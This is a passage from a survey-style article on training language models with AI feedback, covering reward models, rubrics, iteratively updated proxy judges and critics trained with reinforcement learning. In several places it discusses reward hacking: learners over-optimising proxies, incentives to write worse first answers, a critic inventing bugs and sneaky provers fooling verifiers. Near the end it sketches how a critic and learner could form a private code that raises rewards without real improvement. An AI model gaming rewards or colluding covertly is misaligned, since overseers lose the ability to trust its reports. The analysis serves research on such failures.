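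They also tried leaving out the reward model. One reason was that a reward model goes stale as the learner changes. In their direct version, the judge gives a probability to each score from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average:

s(y | x) = Σ i × P(i | y, x), summed over i = 1 to 10

If the judge gives probabilities of 50% to a score of 8, 30% to 7 and 20% to 6, the average is 7.3, which Lee and colleagues then rescale to lie between −1 and 1. When both methods used a small judge, evaluators preferred summaries from direct scoring to those from the version with a reward model 60% of the time. Direct scoring fixes the reward model's staleness, but it keeps no more of the judge's words than the reward model does.

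These results don't show that AI and human judgements are interchangeable. The 2026 statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its main title with the textbook, describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer with a model's estimate of it. The consequences depend on how far the two differ and how the difference affects training. An AI judge that slightly favours longer answers may agree with people on most pairs and still push the learner towards longer answers in every update.

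### What developers document now

Both studies used models that newer ones have long surpassed, and developers' current documents describe their training in less detail.

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that the company's training methods have changed significantly since 2023 but still use a constitution at several stages. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the company has moved away from training its model to follow a short list of principles. The constitution now sets out Anthropic's intentions and the reasons for them. Claude uses the constitution to write training data, including rankings of possible responses and responses that fit its values, so the model still both writes examples and compares answers, as it did in 2022. The post does not explain how the rankings affect the weights, so they may or may not be converted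 into a scalar reward.

Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning", which could mean judgements by people, models, or both. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 states that reinforcement learning teaches its reasoning models to think before they answer, which leaves open what supplies the reward. Together, these documents show that preferences and reinforcement learning remain in use, but not how much of a judge's reasoning is kept when feedback is converted into rewards.

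### Rewards from a corrected answer

One way to keep more information is to have the reward model write text. Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, trained a reward model to rewrite answers. They used ordinary preference data, in which each prompt x has a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and minimised

loss = −E[ log P(y⁺ | x, y⁻) + log P(y⁺ | x, y⁺) ]

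The first term trains the model to turn a rejected answer into the preferred one, and the second trains it to leave a good answer unchanged.

Zhou and colleagues call the output language feedback, but it is a corrected answer with no explanation. Reinforcement learning also needs numbers, so they compare the correction with the original token by token. Suppose the learner writes "Anna moved the meeting to Friday because Tom is ill", and the reward model changes "Friday" to "Monday":

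| Part of the learner's summary | Reward per token | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Anna moved the meeting to" | +1 | matches the correction up to the first difference |
| "Friday" | −1 | differs from what the reward model would write |
| "because Tom is ill" | 0 | matches again, but comes after a difference |

The method keeps the location of the error but loses the reason for the change. It could also penalize a good paraphrase, because any wording the reward model would not have chosen looks like an error.

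Zhou and colleagues compared their method with PPO guided by an ordinary reward model, using GPT-4 as the judge. The new method's win rate against PPO ranged from 68% to 88% across two models and three tasks. In dialogue summarisation with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, ordinary PPO made summaries about 15 units longer on average, while the new method added only 2. The preference data probably explains this difference, since the preferred summary was the longer one in 61% of pairs and an ordinary reward model can learn that length predicts success.

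Summing the token rewards into one score per answer still produced win rates of 67% to 79%, so much of the improvement came from training the reward model to write good answers. The location of the errors contributed the rest. Both positive and negative token rewards were necessary. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the negative ones, Gemma often learned to write nothing, which avoids every penalty.

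### Rubrics

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for judging an answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every training question its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. A judge marks each criterion c_j as 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and the reward is the weighted average

r(x, y) = Σ w_j × c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j

The weights w_j are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. Consider a medical question with one criterion of each type:

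| Criterion | Weight | Reward if the answer fails only this one |
|---|---|---|
| Names the likely cause | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Recommends seeing a doctor within a day | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| Uses plain language | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| Avoids suggesting an unsafe dose | 0.9 | 0.69 |

A developer can read the criteria to find out why an answer lost points, but the learner still receives only one number. In this example, suggesting an unsafe dose lowers the reward by only 0.07 more than forgetting to recommend a doctor, and adding more criteria would make each of these penalties smaller.

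In another version, the judge reads the rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This generally worked better than the fixed formula, but it is harder to inspect. A generic rubric for all questions did worse because it missed what each question required.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on health questions and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, where doctors had written the criteria for marking:

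| Source of the reward | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, with no extra information | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |

A rubric or a reference answer alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. Gunjal and colleagues state that even their weakest rubric significantly beat the judge with a reference answer, but it did so by only 0.3 points. The test may also favour rubrics, because HealthBench marks answers against criteria. On multiple-choice science questions, which are not marked this way, rubrics improved on the plain rating by at most 7% in relative terms.

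Rubrics can also help where a program can check the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, points out that a reward for correct answers ignores the reasoning behind them. For example, the Knights and Knaves solution that carried out none of its 14 steps would fail a criterion that requires carrying them out.

A rubric differs from a comment mainly in timing. Someone writes the rubric before the learner answers, so it can cover only the mistakes its author expected, but a learner in training keeps making new ones.

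### Ye and Benton's repeated rounds

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) collect new comments as the learner changes. They study tasks that experts can judge well but only in small quantities. A *proxy reward model* scores the learner's answers during training, and an expert occasionally writes comments, which are used to improve the proxy but never shown to the learner.

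Each training round begins with reinforcement learning against the proxy's scores. The learner improves at first, then starts to exploit the proxy's mistakes. When the expert's score begins to fall, training stops, the expert comments on the latest answers, and the proxy learns from those comments. Training then continues against the updated proxy.

As in the iterative version of GRPO, the learner and its judge each respond to changes in the other, so this method resembles a repeated game more closely than most of those discussed so far. However, the proxy's only objective is to agree with the expert, and it is not rewarded when the learner fails.

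Ye and Benton tested the idea on two tasks. In both, a stronger language model played the human expert:

| | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Proxy at the start | the same model | the same model |
| Expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Task | a 1,000-word story on a suggested topic | a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment on an AI alignment proposal |
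| Training prompts | 500 | about 300 |

The expert writes a detailed critique and then gives a score out of 100. To find the highest score the learner could reach, Ye and Benton first trained it directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. Scores rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They measured every other method by the share of this gap that it recovered:

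performance gap recovered = (expert's score after training − score before) / (highest score − score before)

The highest score is partly a matter of judgement, because the learner's answers all became alike beyond a certain point and Ye and Benton decided where to stop.

Training against the original proxy, which had the same grading instructions as the expert, recovered 8% of the gap for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 points). Over-optimisation began within a few hundred steps.

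### Better instructions for the proxy

The cheapest way to improve the proxy is to change its prompt. Ye and Benton's procedure for doing so is:

1. Sample new answers from the learner and have the expert grade them.
2. Show a strong model ten answers with the expert's and the proxy's gradings, and have it write a rubric that would bring the proxy closer to the expert.
3. Repeat step 2 to produce 20 rubrics for stories, or 10 for plans. Test them on 800 or more answers that the expert has graded, and keep the best three.
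4. Train the learner for 50 steps, averaging several gradings of each answer to reduce noise.
5. Have the expert grade 100 new answers. If the average has not fallen significantly, go back to step 4. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

Most of the expert's work goes into testing rubrics and checking for over-optimisation. Each rubric draws on only ten of the expert's critiques.

For stories, rubrics recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 expert gradings, around 50 times fewer than direct training. Nearly all of the improvement came after the first update, and later rubrics did not produce a similar gain. For plans, rubrics also recovered about 35%, with about 30 times fewer gradings, but the original prompt had already recovered 39%. The difference is less than one point on the expert's scale, so prompting probably made no difference to Haiku. Haiku may already have been good enough at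 grading that written guidance added little.

Showing the proxy a few complete gradings as examples mostly failed. The exception was giving every story prompt its own examples, which recovered about 35% of the gap but required around 5,000 gradings. Ye and Benton also tried choosing the answers on which the proxy was most uncertain or disagreed most with the expert, but this worked no better than choosing at random.

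### Fine-tuning the proxy

Changing the proxy's weights worked much better. Ye and Benton first fine-tuned it to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores of answers from the untrained learner. They then updated it every few hundred steps with gradings of the learner's latest answers. These are the results for all the methods:

| Task and proxy | Gap recovered | Expert gradings compared with direct training |
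|---|---|---|
| Stories, original prompt | 8% | only to check progress |
| Stories, rubrics | up to 35% | about 50 times fewer |
| Stories, fine-tuned on fewer gradings | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer |
| Stories, fine-tuned on more gradings | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Plans, original prompt | 39% | only to check progress |
| Plans, rubrics | about 35% | about 30 times fewer |
| Plans, fine-tuned | 100% | 10 times fewer |

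The smallest version for stories used 3,000 gradings at the start and 1,500 more in each later round. Far fewer would not have been enough, because fine-tuning on a few gradings at first made the proxy agree less with the expert. If people did the grading at the speed and price of ILF's annotators, the first 3,000 gradings would take 1,350 hours and cost $69,000.

To test whether the repetition mattered, Ye and Benton used the proxy from each round to train a new learner from the beginning. The proxies from the second and third rounds could recover the whole gap, but the first-round proxy, which was trained only on answers from an untrained learner, could not. All of the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well at the start of training, but only the later ones still agreed after several hundred steps. Those proxies had learned from comments on the kinds of answers that reinforcement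 learning produces.

### Comments without scores and scores without comments

Two comparisons on stories separate the effect of the expert's comments from that of the expert's scores. In one, Ye and Benton used only the scores. They added an output to the proxy that predicted the expert's score directly, and trained it on as many examples as the version that recovered the whole gap. The learner over-optimised against this proxy within 200 steps in every round. Each update brought the proxy back into agreement with the expert, but the two quickly diverged again.

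In the other comparison, Ye and Benton kept only the expert's comments. The proxy read each answer with its comment and wrote its own grading, including a score. They removed any gradings that mentioned the comment and fine-tuned the proxy to produce the rest without seeing the comment. This is self-distillation applied to the judge instead of the learner. The proxy recovered about 80% of the gap, matching both ordinary fine-tuning on an equal number of examples and a version that also saw the expert's scores.

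These results suggest that an expert could write comments and never give a score. The learner still trains on numerical scores, but the proxy produces them after learning how the expert judges.

These results do not prove that the comments made the difference, because the scores-only proxy gave its number immediately, while the others wrote out their reasoning first. Some of the others' robustness could come from reasoning before scoring, regardless of the expert's comments. A fairer test would train a proxy to write its own reasoning and reward it for arriving at the expert's score, without showing it any comments.

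The same expert model supplied the feedback and scored the final answers, so a learner that exploited its preferences would appear to have improved. The collapse into similar answers during direct training suggests that the expert's score is an imperfect measure of good writing. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. They report that results varied little between runs compared with the differences between methods, which is plausible for the gap between 8% and 80% but not for the gap between 35% and 39%.

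### Predicting whether a proxy will help

It would save a lot of computation to know in advance whether a proxy is worth training against. Ye and Benton start from the effect of one small update. If training changes the probability of each answer in proportion to the advantage that the proxy gives it, A_pr, then the average expert reward changes by approximately

ΔJ_exp ≈ η × E[ R_exp × A_pr ]

where η is the size of the step and R_exp is the expert's reward. The expert's score should rise if the proxy tends to favour the answers that the expert favours. To put this on a common scale, they calculate the *advantage correlation*

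ρ = E_x[ E_y[ A_exp × A_pr | x ] / ( σ[A_exp | x] × σ[A_pr | x] ) ]

where A_exp is the advantage under the expert's scores and σ is the standard deviation. The calculation compares answers to the same prompt x and then averages over prompts.

Suppose the expert gives four stories on one topic 70, 60, 50 and 40, and the proxy gives them 80, 85, 75 and 80. The expert's advantages are +15, +5, −5 and −15, and the proxy's are 0, +5, −5 and 0. The correlation between them is about 0.32. The proxy's scores average 25 points higher than the expert's, but this doesn't affect the correlation, because subtracting 25 from each of them would leave the advantages unchanged. The correlation is low because the proxy gives the same score to the stories the expert rated best and worst.

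The correlation was useful for choosing between proxies made in similar ways, such as two rubrics, but much less reliable for forecasting whether the learner would improve. In some later rounds with rubrics, the correlation was positive while the expert's score fell. The approximation also predicted improvement in the great majority of cases, including some in which the learner was getting worse.

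The formula describes one small step from the learner's current answers, but a training run takes hundreds of steps. During training, the learner moves towards answers that the proxy overrates. These answers may have been too rare at the start to affect the correlation. Ye and Benton also saw sudden failures, such as incoherent or extremely long stories, that a small-step approximation would miss. Measuring the correlation accurately takes about a thousand expert gradings, so repeating the measurement often would use up much of what the method saves.

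### Rewriting the learner's prompt

Another possibility is to leave the learner's weights alone and put what the comments teach into its instructions. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, do this through repeated trial and error:

1. Run the learner on a few problems with its current prompt.
2. Collect its reasoning, its score and any text from the evaluation, such as a compiler's error message.
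3. Have a language model diagnose what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
4. Keep the new prompt if the score on those problems improves.

GEPA keeps several prompts and usually revises one that scores best on at least one problem, so that it does not commit too early to a single approach. In a task that required two searches to answer a question, the original prompt was a one-line request for a query. The final version included an instruction to use the second search to look for what the first had missed. For instance, if the first search found the population of a small parish and the question was about the wider region, the second query should name the region.

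GEPA stores its lessons as readable text and uses scores only to decide which prompts to keep. Agrawal and colleagues report that, across six tasks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average while using up to 35 times fewer attempts.

Ye and Benton got much weaker results using the same kind of method as a baseline. With hundreds to thousands of expert gradings, rewriting the learner's prompt did not improve stories and recovered 25% of the gap for research plans. The tasks may explain the difference. A rule about what to search for next is easy to state and follow, but an 8-billion-parameter model told to avoid clichés in its stories can still be unable to do so.

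## Training the critic as a second player

In most of the methods described so far, the critic either stays fixed or, like Ye and Benton's proxy, is trained only to agree with an expert. If training instead rewards the critic for its comments, those comments become moves in the game, and the critic will learn to write whatever earns the most reward. The designer therefore has to decide what makes a comment valuable.

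When a student forgets to carry the ten and answers 25 instead of 35, a designer could reward the critic if a reader likes its remark, if the student's next answer is 35, or if the critic correctly judges 25 to be wrong. These rewards often coincide, but a critic can earn any of them without teaching the student anything.

### Ratings of the comment

Early work relied on people's opinions of critiques. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) measured how well a model could use criticism to choose among its own answers. One method picked the best of several answers with a *discriminator*, a model trained to predict whether an answer has flaws worth criticising. In another, the model critiqued each answer, and the choice was based on how severe the flaws were. If the discriminator chooses better, the model can detect flaws that it does not mention in its critiques.

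On three simple tasks, including addition, choosing answers using critiques worked better than using the discriminator. But a human had checked whether each critique was valid, an advantage the discriminator lacked. The study therefore also used a model that predicted how helpful people would find a critique, and treated an answer as poor if its critique scored highly.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train CriticGPT, a critic that points out problems in code written by other models. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, though most of those tasks did not involve code.

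CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Training on ratings can reward this, because a reviewer who needs help finding bugs may also struggle to recognise an invented one. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones.

### Success of the revised answer

*RL4F* (2023) rewarded the critic for comments that led to better revisions. The critic first learned to imitate written critiques. It was then trained with PPO, while GPT-3, whose weights stayed fixed, used its comments to revise answers. This reward requires problems with known answers, which are usually easier to find than written critiques.

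Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same payoff to programming, in a method called CTRL. The critic and the learner both started as Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, and only the critic's weights changed. Training had two stages:

1. The critic wrote critiques with the results of running the program in front of it, then learned to produce those critiques without seeing the results.
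2. The critic wrote several critiques of the same program. The learner revised the program once for each critique, and a critique earned 1 if the revision passed every test and 0 otherwise. GRPO then updated the critic's weights.

The payoff is noisy because a good critique can precede a bad revision by chance. Training with PPO was unstable because the value model could not reliably estimate a critique's value, so Xie and colleagues used GRPO instead.

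These are the results on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, as percentages of all problems:

| Critic | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 7.88 |
| Untrained | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| After stage 1 | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| After stage 2 | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |
| After stage 2, five critiques in a row | 9.21 | 0.85 | 16.24 |

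After stage 1, the critic's advice broke 38% of the programs that had been correct. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement from stage 2 came from breaking fewer correct programs, and the rest came from fixing more incorrect ones. The final critic performed as well without test results as an untrained critic did with them. Five rounds with the untrained critic reached only 9.21%, so extra attempts alone do not explain the gain.

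This payoff does not restrict how the critic helps, so it would reward a critic for writing the whole program in its comment. Xie and colleagues found that revisions differed more from the original program after the trained critic's comments than after self-criticism. They interpret this as a willingness to recommend major changes, but revisions would also differ more if the critic supplied more of the solution. On LiveCodeBench, the revised programs passed more often than the originals but also ran out of time more often (16.61% versus 10.54%).

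*ProCrit* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm in images with text, rewards its critic for scoring a draft accurately and again if a fixed reviser model improves the draft after reading the critic's comment. A comment that brings no visible improvement is neither rewarded nor penalized, so the critic can still be rewarded for an accurate score when the reviser fails to use its advice.

### Detection of planted errors

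*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a Self-Play Critic against an opponent that makes mistakes on purpose. Both players start as Qwen2.5 7B. The opponent, called the *sneaky generator*, takes a correct step from a maths solution and rewrites it with an error, and the critic judges whether the step is correct. If the critic detects the error, it earns +1 and the generator earns −1; if it misses the error, the payoffs are reversed.

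Chen and colleagues test each altered step before using it, because the generator could otherwise win by making a harmless change. Another model completes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as an error only if the original leads to a correct answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never does. The critic's training data also includes correct steps, to keep the critic from winning by calling everything wrong.

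After two rounds of this game, the critic's average score on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in maths solutions, had risen from 70.8% to 77.7%. On another test, PRM800K, the first round made the critic reject too many correct steps. It detected 86.1% of the wrong steps, up from 74.2%, but accepted only 59.4% of the correct ones, down from 67.8%. After the second round, it detected 76.9% of the wrong steps and accepted 74.8% of the correct ones.

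The critic learned more when the players were more evenly matched. After one round, the new generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time. When Chen and colleagues added data from these games, the critic's ProcessBench score fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. They then matched the new generator against the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time, and training on those games produced the 77.7% result. They suggest that overfitting may have caused the fall, and that a critic learns little from an opponent it nearly always beats.

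The game still depends partly on human labels, because both players first learned from human-annotated examples in PRM800K. It also rewards only the critic's verdict, not its explanation, so a critic that correctly calls a step wrong earns +1 even if it blames the wrong part of the step.

The trained critic helped models solve problems. When it checked each step and made the solver rewrite any step it rejected, Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 78.0% to 83.0%. But a DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 53.8% to 52.6%.

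A *prover-verifier game* uses a similar contest to improve the solutions. In Kirchner and colleagues' 2024 version, a small verifier learns to predict whether solutions to grade-school maths problems are correct. A helpful prover earns a reward when the verifier accepts its correct solutions, and a sneaky prover earns one when the verifier accepts its wrong solutions. The helpful prover's reward therefore encourages *legible* solutions, which a weaker checker can follow.

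People working under time pressure became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, and worse at checking the sneaky prover's. Chen and colleagues point out that the method made the model worse at solving problems. The verifier returns a score instead of a comment, but the game gives the learner a reason to make its reasoning easy to criticise, which a reward for correct answers alone does not.

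### Advice that the learner follows

Even a payoff based on the revision can be a poor measure of the critic, because the revision also depends on the learner. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in writing tasks in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. A judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but the same learner did not follow them more closely or improve much more. When given the same critiques, larger learners followed them more closely and improved much more.

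Kim and colleagues therefore designed a payoff called TAIScore. A judge reads the prompt, first answer, critique and revision together, then gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the learner acted on it, and whether that aspect of the answer improved. This is a form of credit assignment between the two players, though it relies on the judge's reading instead of a comparison with what would have happened without the critique.

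They trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter critic, each with a different payoff, and compared them with an untrained critic 15 times as large. The learner was Qwen3 8B, which scored 72.33 on WritingBench before revising. The last column shows its score after DPO training on pairs in which a judge preferred the revision to the first answer:

| Critic | Immediate gain from revision | Score after training the learner |
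|---|---|---|
| None | +0.97 | not tested |
| Untrained, 120 billion parameters | +1.49 | 75.41 |
| Rewarded for the judge's rating of the critique | +1.90 | 75.18 |
| Rewarded for a better revision | +2.11 | 75.63 |
| Rewarded with TAIScore | +2.78 | 75.96 |

TAIScore did best, but the choice of payoff changed the final score by less than 1 point. Training on revisions raised the score by about 3 points. The main comparison does not include a learner trained on revisions made without a critique. Since a judge selected only the revisions that improved on the first answer, such a learner might also have improved a good deal.

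The content of the critiques mattered during revision. When the learner received a TAIScore critique written for a different example, its gain fell from 2.78 to 0.55, less than its gain with no critique.

### When both players change

Like a proxy reward model, a critic can go stale as the learner changes. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) presents ECHO, a method that updates the critic and the learner together. The learner attempts a task, such as finding a product in an online shop, and an external reward model scores the attempt. The critic sees the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques. The learner then retries the task once for each critique. Both are trained with GRPO, where the learner's reward is the score of each new attempt and the critic's reward is the improvement over the first attempt.

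Qwen3 4B averaged 77.9 across four kinds of task when trained with ECHO, compared with 70.6 with ordinary GRPO. When the critic's weights were frozen, ECHO's average was 69.5. Freezing the critic lowered the score particularly sharply in a simulated science laboratory, to 68.6, compared with 82.9 for the full method and 79.1 for GRPO.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the frozen critic going stale, and they did find that the learner's typical mistakes changed during training. But the frozen critic seems to have had no training, so the result may show only that a trained critic is better than an untrained one. A fairer test of staleness would train a critic against an early version of the learner and then freeze it.

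Kim and colleagues came closer to that test. They alternated between training the critic and training the learner for three rounds, using the same total number of prompts and preference pairs as in single-stage training. This raised the WritingBench score from 75.96 to 76.72. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, three human judges preferred the alternating method in 36 cases and single-stage TAIScore training in 5, so the improvement does not depend only on a model's judgment of writing. The critic may not account for all of the improvement, because the learner also trained on fresh revisions in each round instead of on one batch from its original version.

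### When poor first answers pay

Cooperation between critic and learner might suggest paying both of them for the improvement from first answer to revision. But the learner writes both answers, so it can increase the improvement by making the first one worse. Suppose one dialogue takes an answer from 0.2 to 0.9, and another takes it from 0.8 to 0.95:

| Payoff | 0.2, then 0.9 | 0.8, then 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
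| Improvement | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Sum of the two scores | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Better of the two scores | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| ECHO's reward for the critic | 1.50 | 0.69 |

When the reward is the improvement in score, the learner receives more than four times as much for the dialogue with the poor first answer, even though both answers in it are worse. Rewarding the sum of the two scores favours the other dialogue. Rewarding only the higher score does too, but only slightly, and it would give a first answer scoring 0.2 the same reward as one scoring 0.8 if both led to a second answer scoring 0.95.

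Bezalel and colleagues rewarded their learner, CORGI, for the best score in a dialogue. On first attempts, the version trained without feedback matched CORGI with Llama 3 and beat it with Llama 2, although CORGI overtook it in later attempts. This doesn't show that CORGI made its first attempts worse on purpose, but it does show the drawback of a reward that gives them little weight. Bezalel and colleagues attribute the difference to the greedier approach of the version trained without feedback.

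Paying only the critic for improvement is safer, because the first answer already exists when the critic writes its comment. ECHO uses a modified form of this payoff,

critic's reward = ln[ (1 − s₀ + 0.1) / (1 − s₁ + 0.1) ]

where s₀ is the score before the critique and s₁ is the score after it. The purpose of the logarithm is to give more credit for the last small improvements to a nearly perfect attempt. In the table, it still favours the dialogue with the poor start.

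This preference disappears when GRPO calculates the critic's advantages. All eight critiques in a group concern the same attempt and share the same s₀, so subtracting the group's mean removes it. Only the effect of the logarithm on s₁ remains. If three new attempts score 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, the advantages are about −1.37, 0.39 and 0.98 with the plain improvement, and −1.28, 0.11 and 1.16 with ECHO's formula. The critic therefore gains more from turning a good attempt into a perfect one with ECHO's formula. Using the plain improvement instead lowered Qwen3 4B's score by about 3 points in the online shop and 4 in the science laboratory.

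None of the jointly trained systems described here rewards the learner for improvement. ECHO rewards it for the score of the new attempt, and TAIScore training lowers the probability of the first answer relative to the preferred revision. The danger in the example is therefore a prediction from the payoffs, not an observed failure.

### A leader and a follower

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, give the players opposite interests. In a *Stackelberg game*, one player moves first and the other responds after seeing the move. Here, the leader writes an answer y to a prompt x, and the follower reads both and writes a second answer, y′. A preference model estimates the probability that people would prefer y to y′. Leaving out penalties for moving too far from the original models, the objective is

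max over leaders π, min over followers ω, of E[ p(y ≻ y′ | x) ]

The leader's payoff is higher when its answer is preferred to the follower's response, and the follower's is higher when its response is preferred, so a poor first answer lowers the leader's payoff. At a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, the follower gives its best response to every answer, and the leader chooses the answer that does best against those responses. Pásztor and colleagues prove that exactly one such equilibrium exists when both penalties are positive.

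The same model plays both leader and follower. The follower's prompt contains only the question, the leader's answer and the fixed instruction "Improve the previous answer!" The players exchange no written comments, so the game formalises revision but never requires the leader to understand criticism.

Defining the game with preferences instead of scores matters when people disagree. Suppose three equally large groups rank three answers as follows:

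| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No single set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The follower's best response to A is C, to C is B, and to B is A, so repeated refinement cycles through all three answers. Someone in group 1 will therefore see A within three answers, whichever answer the leader gives first. Three answers drawn at random with replacement would include A only 70% of the time.

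In experiments with a small Qwen model, the preference model rated the follower's answer above the leader's 60.5% of the time. The preference model had also supplied the training signal, so this is weak evidence that people would prefer the follower's answers. In a larger test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and separate benchmarks, the follower scored 44.6% on AlpacaEval, which approximates human preferences, compared with 35.0% for the leader. But the follower scored only 61.9% on a test of following precise instructions, compared with 71.7% for the leader.

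### What repetition makes possible

In all of these games, training rewards a move based on the result of one exchange or one dialogue. In a repeated game in the strict sense, a player would also consider how its moves affect later rounds.

The critic and learner can face another Prisoner's Dilemma if length penalties lower a player's reward for careful work. Suppose a careful comment lowers the critic's reward by 1 and raises the learner's by 2, and a careful revision lowers the learner's reward by 1 and raises the critic's by 2. If both are careful, each gains 1 per round. If only one is careful, the careless player gains 2 and the other loses 1.

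As before, if there is no known last round, both players can threaten never to cooperate again after one betrayal. Honest and careful criticism is then an equilibrium if each round counts at least half as much as the one before, though mutual carelessness is still an equilibrium too.

Current training gives the players little chance to use such threats. Training dialogues usually have a fixed maximum number of rounds. Threats have no force in the last round, so cooperation fails there, and in this game the same reasoning then rules it out in every earlier round. Only the weights carry over between dialogues, and GRPO does not reward a comment for its effect on the learner several training rounds later. Cooperation through threats would require very long dialogues or a memory that lasts between them, along with rewards that cover the whole period.

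A critic and a learner can develop a private code without threats or memory. Suppose the critic knows the right answer is option C but must not reveal it. If it happens to begin its comments with "Check" slightly more often when the answer is C, and the learner happens to choose C slightly more often after that word, both earn more. Training would strengthen both habits until the word became a code. In writing tasks, a code could instead prompt the learner to use a style that the judge overrates. In both cases, the players' rewards would rise without any improvement in criticism or reasoning.

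The studies in this section report neither a private code nor a strategy that punishes past behaviour, so both remain theoretical. Researchers have, however, observed critics adapting to particular learners. Kim and colleagues trained critics for three different learners and used each critic to help train Qwen3 8B. The critic made for Qwen3 8B raised its WritingBench score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for the critic made for a smaller Qwen model and 2.29 for the critic made for a small Llama model.

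A critic that relied mainly on a private code should be almost useless to a learner that didn't know the code. These results therefore suggest that most of the benefit came from ordinary advice. The remaining difference could come from advice suited to the learner's ability, a shared code, or both.

CTRL provides similar but less consistent evidence. Its critic, trained only with Qwen, raised GPT-4o's success rate on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0%. On LiveCodeBench, however, the untrained critic helped GPT-4o more than the trained one. The control with mismatched critiques cannot distinguish useful advice from a hidden code, because a code specific to each answer would fail that test too. Having another model reword each critique would be more informative, since that should preserve useful advice but disrupt a code that depends on the wording.

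Tom Schaul's position paper *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) considers how far players could improve in a closed system, where nothing enters from outside. It argues that an agent could master any desired ability if it met three conditions:

- Its feedback is informative enough and aligned with what the designers want.
- Its experience covers a wide enough range.
- It has enough capacity and computing resources.

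Schaul uses the term *Socratic learning* for learning in which the agent's inputs and outputs are both language, so it can learn from what it writes. He proposes organising this learning as many language games, each with rules for the interaction and a score for every player. Playing many games could widen the agent's experience, but each game still needs a score that reflects what people want.

Each of the trained critics here relies on some signal from outside the game. CTRL uses unit tests, SPC uses problems with known answers, and TAIScore uses a larger judge. ECHO depends on an external reward model for both players' payoffs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if that model is biased, the critic may learn to exploit the bias and pass it on to the learner.

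## When the feedback is wrong, vague or self-interested

A critic doesn't need a private code to lead a learner astray. Suppose the student who answered 25 to 18 + 17 had heard one of these remarks instead of the one about carrying the ten:

| Remark | Problem | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| "8 + 7 is 14" | incorrect | A judge who knows the answer checks each error that the critic reports |
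| "Check your work" | vague | Replace specific comments with a generic one and see how much revisions suffer |
| "You misapplied positional notation" | this student can't use it | Give the same comment to several learners and compare their revisions |
| "Great effort, nearly there!" | the critic wants to be liked | Compare what the critic gains from a comment with what the learner gains |

How well a comment reads is a poor guide to any of these, as Kim and colleagues' writing experiments showed.

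*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured how often a critic model's feedback was correct. The critic, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, listed the errors in a smaller model's failed maths solutions without seeing the right answers. Another model that had the answers then checked the lists. Between 73% and 81% of the reported errors were real. The study did not count the errors that the critic missed, so these figures reflect only its false alarms.

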